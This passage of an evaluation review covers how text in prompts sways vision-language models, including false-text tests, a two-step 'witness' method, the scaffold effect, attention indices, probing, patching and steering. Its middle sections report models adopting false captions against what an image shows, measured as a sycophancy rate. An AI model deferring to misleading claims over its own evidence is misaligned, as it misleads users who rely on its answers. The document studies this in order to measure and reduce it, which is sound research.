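Suppose the probabilities of a correct answer are 0.25 with neither input, 0.30 with the image, 0.35 with the text and 0.80 with both. The four scores are 0.05, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, so the item is labelled synergistic. SRCoD turns the scores into shares by taking their exponentials and dividing each by the sum. Here the synergistic share is only 34%. It would be 48% for an item that models always answer correctly with both inputs and never otherwise. The shares can rank the four kinds, but they aren't probabilities that the label is right.

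To check the labels, the researchers had people answer 3,000 items from ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench with restricted inputs. SRCoD's labels matched the human labels on 61% of items on average, versus 42% for a comparison of raw accuracies and 25% for random labels.

An error rate of 39% is too high for sorting items without human checks. The errors can also be systematic. For instance, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if the models in the pool are bad at reading molecular diagrams, the method overestimates how many items with those diagrams need both inputs. The human labels are imperfect too, because whether a person can answer from the text alone depends on what that person knows.

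### Could the model read the image without the text?

Even when a question can't be answered without the image, the tested model may be unable to read the image. Lai and Huang designed a test to separate this inability from the influence of text. They used 499 AI-generated pictures of scenes that defy common sense and 499 ordinary photographs. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question about each picture, along with true, false and irrelevant texts. For the strange pictures, the false text supported the answer that common sense would suggest, much as a prompt in *V-FAT* describes a blue banana as yellow.

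Besides the text-following rate, they report a sycophancy rate, the share of items on which the answer both adopts the false claim and is wrong about the picture. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the two conditions separately. It gave half credit for uncertain answers and refusals, which do not count as wrong in the sycophancy rate.

The table shows the results for the strange pictures, in per cent. Both Qwen models have 235 billion parameters.

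| Model | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy, true text | Accuracy, false text | Text-following | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 17.8 | 7.9 | 92.0 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3 | 44.1 | 66.7 | 29.3 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 35.7 | 22.0 | 41.7 | 54.3 | 48.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 29.3 | 52.3 | 54.0 | 37.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.1 | 38.3 | 49.3 | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 56.2 | 60.1 | 77.8 | 14.2 | 10.4 |

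Claude's two rates differ by 16.5 points, so on nearly a third of the items where it followed the text, its answer was not simply wrong about the picture. Counting every answer that followed the text as an error would exaggerate the problem.

The sycophancy rate has its own weakness, because it includes no comparison without the text. GPT-5.1's rate was 89%, but its accuracy was only 26.3% with the image alone, so it would probably have got most of these items wrong anyway. The false text lowered its accuracy by 18.4 points. On the ordinary photographs, false text lowered its accuracy by 24.9 points, from 64.0%.

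For the other five models, accuracy rose when the false text was present. This doesn't show that the false text helped them, because the prompt containing it also told the models to give priority to the image, and the image-only prompt did not. Strangely, the same five models also did better with false text than with true text. Lai and Huang had no separate human check of the true texts, so some may be unhelpful or inaccurate.

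The results also depend on who wrote the texts. When GPT-4o rewrote them for 100 of the strange pictures, GPT-5.1's accuracy with false text was 68.0%.

### The context-blind witness

To find out when the text misleads the model, Lai and Huang split the task into two steps. In the first, the model acts as a context-blind witness: it receives only the image and the question and writes a report of what it sees. In the second, a new call to the model receives the question, the text and the report, but not the image, and gives the final answer. Its instructions are to prefer the report when the witness is confident and to rely on the text when the witness is unsure or reports that the evidence isn't visible.

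With this procedure, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the strange pictures with false text rose from 7.9% to 84.2%. Accuracy was 63.7% when the witness also received the false text, so most of the improvement came from working in two steps. Hiding the text from the witness added the other 20.5 points, which shows that the text affected how the model described the picture, not just how it chose between the picture and the text. Hiding the text also added 3.5 to 8.2 points for four of the other models, but it lowered Kimi K2.5's accuracy by 5.2 points.

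The witness's reports were correct on only 49.7% of these items when scored directly as answers. When the second call, which had no picture and a false text, converted the reports into answers, 84.2% were correct. Many of the reports scored as failures must have contained the correct information. They may have failed because they described the scene without clearly answering the question. A tester who uses a witness to check whether a model can read an image should therefore convert the report into an answer before scoring it.

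After scoring the witness this way, testers can sort items by whether it reads the picture correctly. If it does and the model then gives the text's answer, the text has overridden something the model could see. If it doesn't, the visual evidence was weak, and following the text may be sensible.

However, the check depends on the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.6% in the image-only runs and 39.7% as the witness, although both had the same inputs, a picture and a question.

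### Does the prompt's wording act as a cue?

A few words in the prompt saying that an input is present can change a model's answer as much as the input itself. In *The Scaffold Effect*, Vu and Balloccu (2026) asked 12 open-weight models of 2 to 72 billion parameters to decide which of 1,772 people had major depression, based on their written clinical records. Of these people, 701 had it. Some prompts also included brain scans, which are nearly useless for detecting depression. In earlier studies of the same people, classifiers that used single measurements from the scans were 54 to 56% accurate.

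The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of depression diagnoses that are correct) with recall (the share of depressed people the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These are the scores of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model with one of the largest changes:

| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Clinical record | 0.153 |
| Record, and a phrase saying that MRI data are included | 0.728 |
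| Record, phrase, and the actual scans and measurements | 0.723 |
| Record, phrase and measurements, with an unrelated picture | 0.728 |

The unrelated picture was a dog or a science-fiction image of a brain. The phrase alone produced the whole gain, without any MRI data. Someone who compared only the first and third rows would wrongly conclude that the scans had made the model far better at diagnosis.

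The phrase is the same for every patient, so it can't contain information about who is depressed. Based on the precision and recall, the model diagnosed depression in about 58 people without the phrase, all correctly, and in about 499 with it, of whom 437 were depressed. The clinical records already contained the information, and the phrase made the model more likely to answer "depression". The unrelated sentences in Wang and colleagues' experiment similarly shifted the threshold for "yes", but that shift lowered accuracy.

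For two models, Vu and Balloccu also measured the average change in the probability of "depression". The phrase alone accounted for 72% of the total change in Qwen2.5-VL-3B (0.458 of 0.636) and 73% in Ministral-3-3B (0.215 of 0.295). They summarise the share as 70 to 80% and call the phenomenon the scaffold effect.

A false statement that fMRI data were available raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's F1 to 0.702, whereas a remark about the weather lowered it to 0.056. The increase therefore came from the mention of a medical test, not just from adding a sentence.

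The effect doesn't hold across all models and records, though. The MRI phrase raised F1 in 10 of the 12 models, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained less than 0.02 and Qwen3-VL-2B's score fell from 0.546 to 0.280. On a second set of records, about cognitive decline, six models improved and six got worse.

The form of a question can also introduce a cue. *Tinted Frames* (2026) compares open, yes/no and multiple-choice versions of the same questions in five model families. In one example, the open question is "On which side is the tap?" and the answer is "left". The yes/no version asks whether the tap is on the right, which puts the wrong answer into the prompt. A tester measuring the effect of a caption therefore has to use the same form of question with and without the caption, and keep any announcement of the caption in both prompts.

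### One item, from the rule to the reported effect

To apply the four conditions to the chest X-ray, the tester writes down a rule for each question before running the model. For "What does the image show?", radiologists who see only the X-ray determine the correct answer, pneumonia, and the history must not affect the model's answer. For the diagnosis, the correct answer, a bruised lung, comes from a later scan, and the history counts as evidence.

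The tester then runs the model on four inputs. In this invented example, the model gives the same margins whichever question it receives. A positive margin favours "bruised lung".

| Input | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray | −1.1 | Pneumonia |
| X-ray and "The patient's history is available" | −0.6 | Pneumonia |
| X-ray and history, with the same announcement | 1.4 | Bruised lung |
| A healthy person's X-ray and the history, with the same announcement | 2.3 | Bruised lung |

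The first row, the context-blind reading, matches the radiologists' answer, so the model can read this image. In the last row, the model reaches the correct diagnosis even with the wrong X-ray. The item therefore can't show whether the model needs the image to make a diagnosis, although the real X-ray lowers the margin by 0.9.

The margin moved by 2.5, but the second row shows that 0.5 of the change came from the announcement, which contains no information about the patient. The content of the history moved the margin by 2.0. A history that is twelve times as probable with a bruised lung should move it by ln 12, or about 2.5, so the effect of the history was too small. The total change matches the expected 2.5 only because it includes the effect of the announcement.

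The tester now records the item's results twice, once for each question. For "What does the image show?", the model could read the image, but the history changed its answer from correct to wrong. For the diagnosis question, the item did not require the image, and the history changed the answer from wrong to correct. The effect toward the cue is 2.0 in both entries.

That equality is a fault in the model. If it had interpreted the first question correctly, its margin would have stayed near −1.1 whatever the history contained. Asking both questions about each item shows whether a model adjusts its use of text to the task, as the models in Ma and Lin's experiment partly did with sound and images.

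### The objection that testers can choose flattering subsets

Conditioning gives testers more results to choose from, and a company could publish only the group of items on which its model did well. Honest testers face the same problem. Four yes-or-no conditions divide the items into 16 groups. If the text had no effect in any of them, and the tester ran an independent test at the 5% level in each, the chance of at least one significant result would be

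1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

Testers can guard against this by writing down the conditions, the groups and the main comparison before they see any results. They should also set aside some of the items and use them only to check what they found in the rest, because a group that stood out by luck has a 5% chance of being significant again. They should publish the results for every group along with its size, including those with no effect, so that readers can recombine them.

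Testers should sort the items using only runs without the text whose effect they are measuring. If they sorted by the model's answers with the text, they would put the successes in one group and the failures in another, and the groups would differ even if the text had no effect.

Selecting models can have the same effect as selecting items. Vu and Balloccu found that the phrase accounted for 72% and 73% of the improvement in calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) in the two models with the largest gains on the depression records. They later examined two more models and again found that the phrase accounted for most of the improvement. But all four were small models chosen because they reacted to the phrase, so they can't show how large its share would be in the other eight.

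Conditioning leaves fewer test items in each group. If a tester divides 400 items evenly into 16 groups, each has 25. If a fifth of the answers flip, the standard error of the effect on accuracy in each group is about √(0.2/25), or 9 percentage points, so only very large effects would be detectable. It is better to choose the two or three conditions that matter most for the task and have enough items in each group.

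### Keeping only the items that a model solves unaided

Many researchers deal with the third condition by discarding every item that the model gets wrong without the text. Each remaining error then appears to be caused by the text. Zhang, Ding and colleagues built ConText-VQA this way, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues used a related filter. This screening can bias the results in several ways.

The most obvious effect of conditioning the test on the task is that text can no longer raise the model's accuracy. Suppose a test has equal numbers of three kinds of item. Without text, the margins for the correct answer are 3, 1 and −1, so the model gets the first two kinds right and its accuracy is 67%. A misleading text lowers every margin by 1.5, and a helpful one raises it by 1.5.

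| | All items | Only items solved without text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without text | 67% | 100% |
| With misleading text | 33% | 50% |
| With helpful text | 100% | 100% |
| Effect of misleading text | −33 points | −50 points |
| Effect of helpful text | +33 points | 0 |

The misleading and helpful texts move the margins equally far, and across all items they change accuracy by equal amounts in opposite directions. After screening, the misleading text seems to lower accuracy more, while the helpful text seems to have no effect on it.

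Screening also keeps lucky guesses. A model that can read 40% of the pictures and guesses among four options on the rest will be correct on 55% of the items. Guessing accounts for 15 of those 55 points, so the model can't read over a quarter of the items that pass screening. If the tester requires two correct answers, with the options reordered so that the second guess is independent of the first, the share of lucky items falls to about 9%.

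Screening items by image-only accuracy distorts comparisons between models most, because each model is then tested on different items. On Lai and Huang's 499 strange pictures, it would leave roughly 281 items for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 43 would probably be the easiest pictures, so Claude might look more resistant to text than it is. Keeping only the items that all the models solve gives a common set, but the weakest model largely determines it. The selection would also change with the prompt, since Claude scored 31 points higher on the same pictures with the witness prompt.

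A better solution is to keep every item, sort the items by the model's unaided answer, and report the effects on readable and unreadable pictures side by side. If some screening is unavoidable, people can do it instead of the tested model, as clinicians did for Gu and colleagues' 175 questions. Human screening removes pictures that nobody could read, but doesn't favour the items that a particular model happened to get right.

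## What measurements inside the model add

Output tests can show that a model answers correctly when given only a photograph, but gives the text's answer when text is added. They don't show whether the model still detected what was in the photograph. If the text calls a blue sky grey and the model answers "grey", it may have failed to detect the blue, or it may have detected the blue and followed the text anyway. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by measuring values inside the model. This requires access to the model's weights, so all the internal measurements below come from open-weight models.

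### Attention, probes and patching

The model holds a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state, and every layer updates it. The last token's hidden state after the final layer determines the first word of the answer. Small patches of the image are tokens too, so a photograph can take up hundreds or thousands of tokens.

Attention weights record how much each token draws from the others. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, fitted to predict a fact about the input, such as whether the sky is blue. If the probe predicts well on new items, the hidden state contains that fact, but the model may not use it.

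Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in its hidden states. The tester runs the model on two inputs, copies some hidden states from one run into the other at a chosen layer, runs the remaining layers, and records the change in the margin. Suppose both inputs contain the blue-sky photograph, but one passage describes a blue sky and the other a grey one. The margin for "grey" is −1 with the blue passage and 3 with the grey passage. Copying the grey passage's hidden states into the blue run at layer 10 raises its margin from −1 to 2, three quarters of the way to the grey run's margin. Copying them at layer 25 raises it only to −0.9, because information from the passage has already reached later tokens in earlier layers.

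### Attention per token

Attention is the easiest of these to collect. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, summarise it with the Modality Dominance Index (MDI):

MDI = (A_T / n_T) / (A_O / n_O)

A_T is the total attention from the generated answer to the text tokens, and n_T is the number of text tokens. A_O and n_O are the same quantities for the image, video, sound or other non-text tokens. An index above 1 means the average text token gets more attention than the average non-text token. The text includes the question, so the index does not isolate attention to a textual cue.

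On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with pictures, the index for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 2.26 in the first two layers and 33.10 in the last two. The last-two-layer index was 24.46 for the 72-billion-parameter version and 15.63 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. VideoLLaMA3-7B reached 157.53 on questions about videos. The 28.39 published for Kimi-VL probably has a misplaced decimal point, since the accompanying per-token averages give 2.8.

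Rearranging the formula shows where such large values come from:

MDI = (A_T / A_O) × (n_O / n_T)

In the last two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the image received 54.4% of the attention and the text 45.6%. The index still indicates strong text dominance because there were 3,584 image tokens and only about 119 text tokens, a ratio of about 30 to 1.

In *Diagnosing the Curse*, He, Liao and colleagues criticise per-token scores for this reason. Doubling the height and width of an image roughly quadruples its tokens, so an index of 33 becomes 132 even if the image and text keep the same shares of attention. They tested Qwen2.5-VL on images from 112 to 896 pixels on a side, a 64-fold increase in area. They propose comparing only inputs with similar token counts and giving more weight to the layers most associated with correct answers. They report that this removes the false drift towards text.

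An experiment by Wu and colleagues shows the same problem. They repeated the non-text tokens ten times without adding any information. For ChatTS-14B, a model that reads time series, the index in the last layers rose from 3.52 to 16.25, which they interpret as redundant tokens diluting attention. If text and non-text tokens had kept the same shares of attention, the index would have risen tenfold, to 35.2. Their published figures imply that the text's share fell slightly, from about 92% to 88%, even though the index moved towards text.

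The index is also a poor measure of what a model gets from its image tokens. When Wu and colleagues dropped 90% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens at random, the index fell from 15.63 to 3.49 and accuracy fell from 33.2% to 30.3%. When they instead kept the 10% that the vision component attended to most, the index fell about as far, to 3.46, but accuracy rose slightly, to 33.7%.

Wu and colleagues also sorted questions into groups by index value for LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the group with the highest values, removing the images lowered accuracy from 30% to 10%. They conclude that the model neglects images most when images matter most, but the drop means the model was using the images in that group despite its high index. The evidence for either interpretation is weak, because the accuracies are all multiples of 5%, which suggests groups of only about 20 questions.

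Attention weights cannot show the sign of a text effect, because they are never negative and measure only how much the model draws on each token. Changing "grey" to "blue" in a passage could reverse the effect on the answer while leaving every weight the same. Even the attention-based explanation of the straight line through the margins needed a separate term for the margin that the text would produce by itself. Attention can suggest where to look for an effect, but testers have to compare margins or answers to find its direction. Wu and colleagues likewise describe their index as a diagnostic statistic, not a causal measure.

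### Visual information in the question's tokens

A model that attends to text tokens isn't always relying on the text, because those tokens' hidden states can contain information from the image. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) used patching to find out where a model reads visual information when it answers. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B pairs of pictures with the same question but different answers. Then they copied the hidden states of the question's tokens from one run into the other at every layer, so the image tokens came from one picture and the question tokens' hidden states came from the run with the other picture.

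The table shows how often the answer followed the question's tokens, in per cent.

| Task | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98.0 | 91.4 |
| Say where an object is in the picture | 0.0 | 89.9 |

The model named objects by reading directly from the image tokens, but when it related two objects, it first moved the visual information into the question's tokens and read it there. An attention score would count reading from the question's tokens as attention to text, although the information came from the picture.

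Salazar and colleagues also patched one layer at a time and calculated

restoration score = (P_patched − P_original) / (P_donor − P_original)

where each P is the probability of the donor's answer. If the probability is 0.1 in the original run, 0.9 in the donor run and 0.7 after patching, the score is 0.75. They used only pairs that the model answered correctly before patching, so the scores describe successes and don't explain errors.

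The answer format changed the main route the model used to name objects. When the prompt asked for a single word, copying the question's hidden states did not affect which shape the model named. When the prompt listed the allowed answers (circle, square, star and triangle), the same intervention moved substantial probability to the donor's answer. The model was 100% accurate with both formats, so an output test would not have detected the change. Listing the options did not change the main route in the other two tasks, and rewording the question did not change it in any task.

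A model may therefore use a different route for free answers than the one found in a multiple-choice test. InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B showed a broadly similar pattern, although LLaVA also used the question's tokens to locate shapes. Patching every layer gave similar results in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL.

Patching creates combinations of hidden states that never occur in an ordinary run, such as image tokens for a circle beside question tokens computed when the image showed a star, and the model may handle them unusually. In the shape-naming task with free answers, the question's tokens had no influence when the image tokens supported a competing shape. But when Salazar and colleagues replaced the image with random noise and copied in the question's hidden states from an intact run, the model named every shape correctly.

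Blocking the last token's attention to the image also left accuracy at 100%. A researcher who had only blocked attention might have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't read shapes from the image tokens in an ordinary run. Blocking a route, like removing an input, shows whether the model can answer correctly without it. Patching between two intact runs is more like swapping an input, and gives better evidence of which route the model normally uses.

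### Whether the model registered the image

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) addressed the opening question by testing ten models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. Going by the scores at the final layer, the models gave the colour in the picture on 58% to 96% of the items and usually gave the object's familiar colour on the rest. The picture conflicted with a learned association, and the prompt contained no misleading passage.

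If a model calls the banana yellow because it did not encode the blue, its hidden states should contain less information about the colour on those items. The researchers compared each hidden state with the same model's hidden state for an ordinary yellow banana. Depending on the model, the average distance on correct items was 0.81 to 1.20 times the distance on wrong items, and neither was consistently larger. Linear probes could also identify the colour from early layers, and their confidence differed by less than 0.03 between correct and wrong items.

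These results are good evidence that the colour was present in the hidden states even when the models gave the wrong answer. The evidence is strongest for the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2, which had 212 wrong items. LLaVA-OneVision had only 22, too few to rule out a moderate difference. A probe may find information in a form that the model's later layers can't use, so the colour could be present without having made the correct answer more likely.

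Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that the models fail at arbitration, the step that determines which of the two colours a model outputs. They found that across seven models, the gap between the two colours' scores at the final layer correlated strongly with success (0.847), whereas the strength of the visual information did not (0.198). The first correlation is almost true by definition, because the gap is essentially the margin, and the researchers count an item as correct when the margin favours the picture's colour.

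Their patching experiment covered nine of the models, with 100 pictures each. Copying the hidden states of all tokens from the yellow-banana run into the blue-banana run changed 60% to 84% of the answers from the picture's colour to the familiar one. But copying every token's state at any one layer makes the remaining layers repeat the yellow-banana run, at least for the first word of the answer, so the result can't show that the chosen layer decides between the colours. The change also doesn't isolate the learned association, because the copied states come from a picture that shows a yellow banana, for which "yellow" is the correct answer.

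Copying only the image tokens changed 51% to 84% of the answers, while copying only the text tokens changed at most 2%. So at that layer, the colour information that affected the answers was still mostly in the image tokens, as in Salazar and colleagues' object-naming task.

In most of these models, a token can draw only on tokens that come before it. If the photograph precedes the passage, as in Barua and colleagues' prompts, a conflicting passage cannot change the hidden states of the image tokens, only what later tokens take from them. A tester could therefore train a probe to read the sky's colour from the last token's hidden state and apply it to items with a conflicting passage. If the probe still finds blue when the model answers "grey", the information from the image reached the last token but did not determine the answer. Patching the passage's tokens would then show how much of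 the margin they account for.

### Checking the explanation against behaviour

A tester can also ask the model directly what it sees. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had five models of 4 to 12 billion parameters fill in a missing word in a caption. One photograph shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball on a beach, with the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The researchers also asked the models whether soccer was being played, who was playing which game, and whether two false statements that swapped the games were true. They call these checks stages of inference but do not claim that the model goes through them internally.

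Some models occasionally recognised all the relevant facts, passing every check, but still completed the caption wrongly. When the models passed every check, they completed 90% to 98% of the captions correctly, depending on the model and on how strongly it preferred a wrong word without the picture.

Fang and colleagues also looked at items on which the model had chosen a wrong word without the picture and kept it when shown the picture. On these items, four models scored 64% to 93% when asked whether the correct object or activity was present, but only 16% to 30% on the false statements. The models may have failed to work out who was playing what. They may also have tended to answer "yes", which was correct for every question about a true fact and wrong for every false statement.

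A single altered colour is probably easier to register than the relationships in a crowded scene. So models that register the blue of a banana may still miss the relevant part of other pictures they get wrong.

### Steering the preference

If researchers can locate a preference in the hidden states, they can try to change it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, worked with items on which the text in the prompt contradicts the image. They gave the model each question twice, once with an instruction to answer from the text and once with an instruction to answer from the image. They then subtracted the last token's hidden state in the second run from the one in the first and averaged the differences over N questions:

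u = (1/N) Σ (x_text − x_image)

The result, u, is a direction in the space of hidden states that points from the image instruction towards the text instruction. The researchers chose a layer from layers 20 to 23 where the difference was large and consistent. They scaled u to the average length of the hidden states and added it to every token's state while the model answered a conflict item. Subtracting u instead steered the model towards the image.

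The table shows the percentage of items on which each model gave the answer that matched the input the researchers were steering it towards. They counted an answer only if the model chose it in both orders of the options.

| Model | Steered towards | No steering | Instruction only | Best other prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text | 35.4 | 37.7 | 61.1 | 63.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | Text | 20.9 | 31.6 | 38.2 | 42.8 |
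| Qwen2-VL-7B | Image | 15.3 | 32.3 | 34.2 | 48.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Image | 37.5 | 52.8 | 53.1 | 57.1 |

The other prompts asked the model to reason first or gave it four worked examples. Steering did better in every row, but for Qwen2.5-VL-7B it beat the worked examples by only 2.5 points.

Steering shows that a change in this direction is enough to change the answers, but not that the model uses the same direction when it favors one input without being instructed to. Zhang and colleagues found the direction by telling the model which input to use, so adding it may work like a stronger version of that instruction. The added vector is also about as long as the hidden state it changes, which can produce states that the model would not reach in ordinary use. With a larger weight, the outputs became repetitive and meaningless.

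The higher shares also don't show how steering changed the way the model combines its inputs. Steering may have raised the integration weight of one input, or pushed every margin towards that input's answer by the same amount. To find out which, a tester could vary the evidence strength of the text and check whether steering changes how steeply the margin responds. Some of the increase in the shares could also come from models choosing more consistently when the options change order.

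The best layer for an intervention may differ from the layer where the conflict is easiest to see. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also steered three models towards the colour in the picture. In InternVL2, steering at layer 3 raised accuracy by up to 3.8 points. Of 293 answers, it corrected 14 and made 3 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose by at most 0.3 points when they steered at the layer they identified as the point where the picture's colour overtakes the familiar one.

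Steering a model away from text may also make it ignore useful text. On a separate test, Zhang and colleagues raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy from 6.0% to 18.4% with misleading text and from 27.6% to 36.1% with irrelevant text. Testing the steered model with faithful text, as Le and colleagues did with their own adjustment of internal activations, would show whether it discounts all text.
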